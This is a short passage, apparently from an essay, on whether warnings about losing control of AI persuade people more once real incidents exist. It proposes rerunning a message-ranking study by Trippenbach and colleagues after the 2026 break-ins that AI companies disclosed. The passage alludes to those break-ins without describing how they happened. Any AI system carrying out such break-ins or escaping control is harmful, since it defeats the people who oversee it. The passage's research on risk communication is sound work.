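By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI should become more persuasive once people have real cases to picture. When Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test, no AI company had yet disclosed break-ins like those of 2026. They could repeat the test with the same 18 messages. If extinction still ranked last, the break-ins probably didn't make the danger feel much more real. If it moved up, the break-ins would have made people more responsive to the warning, the opposite of what Alexander feared.
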